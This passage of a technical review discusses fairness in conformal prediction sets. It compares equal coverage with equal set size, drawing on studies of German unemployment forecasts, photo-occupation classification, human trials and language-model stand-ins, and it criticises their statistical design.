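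Average set size ranged from 1.11 to 1.33 labels across the pipelines. The pipeline with the smallest average gave both labels, short and long unemployment, to about 11% of people, and the one with the largest gave both to about a third. In a harder version with three labels (under 6 months, 6 to 12 months, and longer), average set size ranged from 1.90 to 2.27, so most models seldom narrowed the forecast to one label.

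In the two-label task, median coverage was 91.2% for everyone, 91.0% for women and 91.1% for non-Germans, all slightly above the 90% target. But among non-Germans, it was 92.7% for men and 88.6% for women. Checking by sex alone or by nationality alone would have missed this gap, a real example of the hidden subgroups that Xu and colleagues describe. With so many calibration cases, chance would move overall coverage by only about 0.1 points, so the extra 1.2 points probably reflect a change in the job seekers or the labour market between 2015 and 2016.

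Broden and colleagues estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in average set size. In the two-label task, the type of model accounted for 31%, scaling the features to a common range for 19%, the amount of training data for 18%, and the interaction between model and scaling for 17%. In the three-label task, the amount of training data contributed most, at 36%. Leaving sex or nationality out of the features made little difference. For the two-label task, they also used a regression to estimate the average effect of each choice on set size and on coverage for non-German women, compared with a baseline of logistic regression on 1,000 scaled training cases.

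| Change from the baseline | Average set size | Coverage of non-German women |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many decision trees) | −0.051 | −2.0 points |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | −0.043 | −1.9 points |
| Elastic net (penalized logistic regression) | +0.027 | +1.6 points |
| Features left unscaled | +0.047 | +2.8 points |
| 25,000 training cases | −0.051 | +0.1 points |

The first four rows illustrate Broden and colleagues' point that lower uncertainty and equal coverage can diverge. Gradient boosting reduces uncertainty by giving a single label to about five more people in every hundred, and pooled calibration keeps overall coverage on target. But non-German women have little influence on the pooled threshold because they are a small part of the data. If a model's confidence about them increases more than its accuracy, their prediction sets miss the true label more often.

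In the last row, however, training on 25,000 cases shrank the sets as much as gradient boosting did, with no loss of coverage for non-German women. How much coverage the minority loses when uncertainty falls therefore depends on how the analyst lowers it. These are average effects from a regression that ignores interactions and explains between 60% and 70% of the variation, so they may not hold for any particular pipeline. Broden and colleagues did not try group-wise calibration, which should repair the shortfall for any group the analyst lists. They leave to future work how much it would enlarge the sets.

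### The size of the trade-off in photographs

Gao and colleagues measured the conflict between equal coverage and equal set size on FACET, a collection of photographs of people. The image model CLIP had to identify each person's occupation from a list of 20, and the groups were age categories, including one for people of unknown age. With pooled calibration, the typical coverage error was 0.8 points (the root mean square over groups, weighted by group size). Equalizing coverage then changed set sizes by a typical 0.17 labels. When every group instead received an average of 2.17 labels, coverage changed by a typical 2.0 points from its level under group-wise calibration.

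| Age group | Test images | Coverage, pooled | Set size, pooled | Set size, group-wise | Coverage change with equal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 740 | 91.8% | 1.96 | 1.88 | +0.5 points |
| Middle | 2,357 | 89.7% | 2.07 | 2.09 | +0.3 points |
| Older | 190 | 89.0% | 2.33 | 1.99 | +2.6 points |
| Unknown | 835 | 89.8% | 2.38 | 2.71 | −4.2 points |

Group-wise calibration doubled the largest difference in set size, from 0.41 labels to 0.83, and its benefit is doubtful. Even if every group's true coverage were exactly 90%, chance alone would produce a typical error of about 0.9 points in a test set of 4,122 images, as large as the error Gao and colleagues measured. They got similar results with 20 different calibration samples, but they used the same test images each time, so this does not rule out chance.

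The figures for older people show the same problem. Their pooled coverage on the test images was already below 90%, yet the threshold calculated from the calibration images was lower for them, which shrank their sets and could only reduce their coverage further. With 190 test images, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4 points. The loss of coverage from equalizing set size is clearer because it is measured by comparing two thresholds on the same images. People of unknown age lost 4.2 points.

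Another of Gao and colleagues' tests, which used short biographies to identify the professions of men and women, showed almost no trade-off. The typical coverage error under pooling was 0.15 points, equalizing coverage shifted set sizes by 0.005 labels, and equalizing sizes shifted coverage by 0.17 points. An analyst with data like these could equalize either coverage or set sizes with little effect on the other.

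Where the standards conflict, Broden and colleagues suggest choosing according to how much of the casework people do. If a computer handles most cases alone, they favour equal coverage, so that its errors do not fall mainly on one group. If caseworkers review many cases, they favour equal set sizes, because larger sets for one group might reinforce stereotypes. Recorded outcomes can show for which groups a model's sets miss the true outcome too often, but researchers cannot use them to test this advice, since no caseworker in the German records saw a prediction set. Broden and colleagues therefore call for field experiments before any agency uses such sets on a large scale.

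## Experiments on people who use the predictions

Romano and colleagues assumed that decision makers who receive equally reliable predictions will treat people more equitably. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran randomized trials whose results went against this assumption. Prediction sets with equal coverage improved people's judgments much more for some groups than for others, and the benefits were less even than with pooled calibration.

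### Trials with 600 paid participants

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks. In the image task, participants saw a photograph for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. In the biography task, they read a short biography and chose the person's occupation from ten options. In the speech task, they listened to an actor and chose which of eight emotions the actor was expressing. The groups were age categories for the photographs, and women and men for the other two tasks.

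Each participant practised on 20 items and then answered 50 that counted, which gave 30,000 answers in all. Participants earned a bonus of one penny for each correct answer and saw the right answer after every item.

In each task, a quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw a prediction set and its stated coverage, about 90%, but could still choose any label. One quarter saw sets from pooled calibration, and another saw sets from group-wise calibration. The last quarter saw what can be called fixed-average sets, whose average number of labels is held at a chosen value overall but can differ between groups.

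Cresswell and colleagues use "disparate impact" for a difference between groups in how much the prediction sets improve accuracy. They measure the improvement in odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Suppose people without help are right half the time about both women and men (odds of 1 to 1). With prediction sets, they are right 75% of the time about women (3 to 1) and two thirds of the time about men (2 to 1). The odds have tripled for women and doubled for men, so the ratio between the groups is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean equal benefit. They estimated the odds with a regression that accounts for the difficulty of each item and the correlation between answers from the same person. Where there were more than two groups, they reported the largest ratio between any two.

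| Task | Sets | Largest coverage gap | Largest size gap | Largest ratio of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Fixed-average | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| Images | Pooled | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Images | Group-wise | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Fixed-average | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Pooled | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
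| Biographies | Group-wise | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Speech | Fixed-average | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |
| Speech | Pooled | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Speech | Group-wise | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Group-wise sets gave a higher ratio than pooled sets in all three tasks. In the speech task, pooled sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for women's voices and 36% for men's, while group-wise sets raised them by 43% and 12%. In the image task, group-wise sets raised the odds by 37% for younger people but lowered them by 9% for older people and for people of unknown age. In the biography task, pooled sets raised the odds by 46% for women's biographies and 63% for men's, while group-wise sets raised them by 91% and 44%.

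### Why equal coverage might make benefits less equal

Cresswell and colleagues begin their explanation with a model for which one group is harder to classify. Pooled calibration tends to undercover that group, so equalizing coverage means adding labels to its sets and removing labels from the easier group's. In an earlier experiment, Cresswell and others had found that people's accuracy depends more on the size of the sets than on their coverage, and that people do best when a set contains a single label. Equal coverage would then give the most useful sets to the group that was already easier to judge.

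Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, built similar sets from the same collection of photographs, and their results fit this account. Switching from pooled to group-wise calibration enlarged the average set for older people from 2.9 labels to 4.3 and shrank it for younger people from 2.2 to 1.6. The share of sets with a single label rose from 50% to 67% for younger people and fell from 19% to zero for older people. But both studies had only 299 calibration photographs of older people, so the large sets for that group may partly reflect chance in which photographs were sampled.

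The trials also led Cresswell and colleagues to regard equal coverage as a form of procedural fairness, which concerns how a system treats people, rather than substantive fairness, which concerns outcomes. They reason that coverage describes the prediction set, not the decision someone makes with it. For example, a hospital could give its doctors prediction sets with 90% coverage for every group, and their diagnoses could still improve for only one group.

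Instead of equal coverage, they propose equalized set size, or an equal share of single-label sets in each group. To support this, they compare the group that gained most with the group that gained least in each task and condition. Differences in set size between these two groups correlated strongly with differences in benefit, while differences in coverage showed no apparent correlation. Equalized set size is still a procedural rule, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the case for it depends on how reliably it leads to fair outcomes.

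The measure of outcomes is open to dispute, because equal improvement preserves any gap that existed before people saw the sets. In the image task, people without help were less accurate about older people than about younger ones. Someone who judges fairness by final accuracy would want the sets to help more with older people.

### Weaknesses in the case for equal size

The biography task is the clearest counterexample to the proposal to equalize set size. The fixed-average sets differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet they gave a ratio of 1.34, the highest in that task. In the image task, the fixed-average sets had a larger maximum size gap than the pooled sets but a lower ratio. None of the conditions was designed to equalize set size between groups, so the trials led to the proposal but did not test it directly.

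Average set size can also be misleading when groups differ in composition. *Tilted Mondrian* separates the difference between two groups' averages into a part that arises within occupations and a part due to the mix of occupations. Suppose men's sets average 1 label in an easy occupation and 3 in a hard one, and women's average 1.2 and 3.2. If 80% of the women but only half of the men are in the easy occupation, the overall averages are 1.6 labels for women and 2.0 for men. Women's larger sets within each occupation contribute +0.2 to the difference (women minus men), but the mix of occupations contributes −0.6. An analyst who equalized the overall averages by enlarging women's sets would worsen the difference within each occupation. For the comparison, the paper instead reweights the two groups so that they have similar profiles, and leaves the sets unchanged.

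The statistical evidence against equal coverage is suggestive but limited. Several estimates did not reach significance at the 5% level, including the apparent harm to older people, who appeared in only 6.5% of the test photographs, so each condition yielded only about 160 answers about them. Cresswell and colleagues tested whether sets helped each group compared with no help, but they gave no margins of error for the ratios and did not test whether group-wise ratios exceeded pooled ones. They rely instead on group-wise sets coming out worse in all three tasks, which would happen one time in eight if either order were equally likely in each task.

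The pooled and group-wise conditions differed in their scoring rules as well as their calibration, because the researchers tuned the rule separately for each condition to keep sets small. In the speech task, the penalty for including labels that the model ranked below third place was 10.49 for pooled sets and 0.43 for group-wise sets. Part of the difference in benefit could therefore come from the scoring rule. A cleaner trial would use the same scores in both conditions and change only the thresholds.

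Another gap is that the trials compared prediction sets with no help, whereas an organization would more often choose between sets and a simpler display. In a March 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman, a researcher who studies how people use uncertain predictions, described an image-labelling experiment from her laboratory that made this comparison. Some participants saw prediction sets with 95% coverage, and others saw the model's top prediction or its top ten, with probabilities. On ordinary images, the sets offered little advantage and sometimes reduced accuracy. On images unlike the model's training data, participants using sets were slightly more accurate than those using either alternative, even though the sets averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones.

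### Language models in place of people

Liu and colleagues replaced the participants with language models to test more methods cheaply. They collected 60,000 answers about biographies for $0.82, whereas Cresswell and colleagues paid participants about £1,500 for 30,000 answers. They kept the three earlier tasks and added a fourth, in which a model placed people from US census data in one of ten income brackets. The groups in this task were five racial categories.

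Besides pooled and group-wise calibration, Liu and colleagues tested three methods. Label-clustered calibration sets one threshold for each cluster of similarly difficult labels and applies it to every group. Group-clustered calibration sets one threshold for each cluster of similar groups. Backward conformal prediction limits the size of the sets instead of fixing coverage in advance, but they raised the limit until coverage reached about 90%.

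The table gives the percentage by which the largest benefit ratio exceeds 1, followed by the largest size gap in labels.

| Method | Images | Biographies | Speech | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 9% / 0.74 | 7% / 0.05 | 11% / 0.04 | 19% / 0.26 |
| Group-wise | 38% / 2.68 | 8% / 0.47 | 79% / 0.58 | 18% / 1.08 |
| Label-clustered | 14% / 0.36 | 2% / 0.03 | 12% / 0.01 | 7% / 0.27 |
| Group-clustered | 15% / 1.28 | 13% / 0.42 | 110% / 0.59 | 23% / 0.41 |
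| Backward | 9% / 0.05 | 0.3% / 0.03 | 17% / 0.01 | 20% / 0.01 |

In the three tasks that people had also done, group-wise sets again gave less equal benefits than pooled sets, but the amount of inequality was very different. With group-wise sets in the speech task, it was 28% for people and 79% for the language model. The model recognized only 21% of the emotions without help, and it was never right when it chose a label outside the set. It depended on the sets far more than people did, so differences in set size had a larger effect.

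The language models' results on biographies matched the human results only after Liu and colleagues changed the analysis. With the regression from the human trials, pooled sets looked less equal than group-wise sets, at 27.4% against 9.9%. Liu and colleagues then added a term for how often the model chose a label from the set, and the order reversed. They argue that language models follow the sets so closely that a fair comparison must adjust for this. But how often a model follows a set may depend on how good the set is, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect under study. Because they made the change after seeing that the results didn't match, the later match is weak evidence that language models can stand in for people.

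Liu and colleagues then compared the methods within each task. In all four tasks, benefits tended to be less equal under methods with smaller coverage gaps and more equal under methods with smaller size gaps. The correlation between size gap and unequal benefit, calculated from their figures, is 0.93 for images, 0.80 for biographies and 0.97 for speech, but only 0.03 for incomes. Each correlation is based on just five methods.

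The results of the income task don't fit either standard well. Group-wise sets gave slightly more equal benefits than pooled sets, even though their size gap was four times as large. Backward sets were almost equal in size across groups but no fairer than pooled sets. Group-wise calibration failed to equalize coverage on the test data, leaving the widest gap of the five methods. The set-up may also be flawed, because the prompts printed in the paper include the person's race when the model receives a prediction set but omit it when the model has no help.

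Sets that benefit groups equally can also benefit them very little. In the income task, group-wise sets contained more than seven of the ten brackets on average and raised accuracy only from 14.7% to 14.9%, while pooled sets raised it to 20.4%. In the image task, backward sets similarly raised accuracy only from 74.0% to 75.5%, compared with 78.8% for label-clustered sets. Liu and colleagues therefore favour label-clustered calibration as a compromise between usefulness and equality, although pooled sets gave slightly more equal benefits for images and speech.

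Chance differences between groups tend to inflate all these ratios, because the measure takes the largest ratio between any two groups and so cannot fall below 1. When Liu and colleagues resampled the language models' answers 1,000 times, the average for pooled image sets was 23%, compared with 9% in the original data. For biographies, the averages were nearly equal, at 9.0% for pooled sets and 9.7% for group-wise sets. The same bias affects the human trials, especially the image task, which has four groups.

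Jesse Cresswell and Mouloud Belbahri worked on both studies, so the two are not independent tests of the idea. Both researchers also helped write the proof by Gao and colleagues that equal coverage and equal size generally conflict.

### What a decision maker needs from a prediction

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a coverage guarantee need not match a decision maker's goals. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can weigh how likely each disease is against the harm each possible mistake would do. A prediction set lists the plausible diseases without indicating which is most likely.

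Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible conditions, A, B and C, whose prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A doctor receives a set with 95% coverage that contains only B and C. If the doctor assigns 95% probability to this set and divides it according to the prior odds, B has a probability of 63% and C 32%. A doctor who treats every label in the set as equally likely gives each 50%. A cautious doctor might ignore probabilities and choose the treatment with the least bad worst case, which could mean treating C if C is deadly. The three doctors may therefore make different decisions from the same set. Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way to use a prediction set without specifying what the decision maker knows and wants.

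This argument weakens both the case for equal coverage and the evidence against it. Both sets of experiments measured accuracy in hindsight, which Hullman and colleagues criticize because it ignores that some errors do more harm than others. A doctor may be right to test for melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely. Adding melanoma to a set could therefore improve the doctor's decision while making a correct first guess less likely. In Liu and colleagues' image data, pooled sets omitted the true label for 15% of older people and 5% of younger people. If the labels were diseases, that difference could matter more than the extra labels needed to remove it.

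Hullman and colleagues also warn against generalizing about the best algorithm from a single experiment, since people may use sets differently when the task or the stakes change. The participants in the human trials were members of the public working on unfamiliar tasks, and more than half were in their twenties. Doctors and judges often have information that the model lacks, and they might use it to choose well from a large set.

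The 2020 article was mainly about numerical intervals, which none of these experiments tested. The length of an interval affects decisions differently from the number of labels in a set. If a college admits anyone likely to achieve a GPA above 3.0, intervals of 3.3 to 3.9 and 3.1 to 4.0 lead to the same decision. If the cut-off is 3.2, the longer interval extends below it, so the decision is unclear. Unequal lengths could therefore be harmless at one college and do considerable harm at another.

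The experiments also did not test Romano and colleagues' main defence of unequal interval lengths, which is that a wide interval may prompt someone to collect better data or improve the model. Participants had to choose a label immediately and could not ask for more information. Hullman and colleagues describe how to add this option to a decision problem by letting the decision maker postpone the choice and gather evidence, with a penalty for doing so. A trial with this option could also let participants reject people whose prospects looked uncertain, and so measure whether wide intervals lead participants to seek better information or to reject more people.
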